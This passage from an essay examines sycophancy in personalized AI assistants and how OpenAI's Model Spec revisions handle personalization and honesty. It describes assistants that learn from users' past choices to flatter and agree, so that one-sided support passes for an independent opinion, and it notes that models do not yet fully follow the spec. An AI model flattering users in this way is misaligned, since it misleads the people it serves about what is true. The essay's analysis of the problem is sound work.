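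These replies are strong when the user is mistaken about a fact, but weaker on matters of opinion. Someone who asks whether a treatment works presumably wants to know, so an answer that merely pleases them defeats the purpose of asking. On matters of opinion, Tolety and colleagues themselves ask whether agreeing with a harmless view is sycophantic at all when no correct answer exists.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the limits apply only to what a system infers, not to what a user requests. A user who asks for a one-sided pep talk knows that it will be one-sided. But when the system has learned a weight on agreement from the user's past choices, the user doesn't know that the assistant's support is one-sided and may take it for an independent opinion. Users can still ask for one-sided support if this learned weight is limited.

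### What OpenAI's rules say about personalization

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, includes a commitment that personalization in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override any principle above the "guideline" level, which is the lowest. According to Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version listed "Don't be sycophantic" one level higher, as a user-level rule. If the rule was still at that level in October, a preference for flattery that ChatGPT had learned from a user's choices shouldn't have been able to override it.

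OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. A new subsection explains how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what a person wants. OpenAI also added a default of supporting people's ability to understand and decide for themselves, which fits poorly with an assistant that simply agrees.

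KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the revision removed most of the detailed rules about style, which should now depend more on users' preferences. Gârbacea recommends a similar division, with flexible style and common standards of honesty. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one overall. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. For personalization, the difficult cases are those where a choice of style or emphasis also changes what the user believes.

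Published rules don't guarantee that a model follows them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. According to KIberblick, OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".
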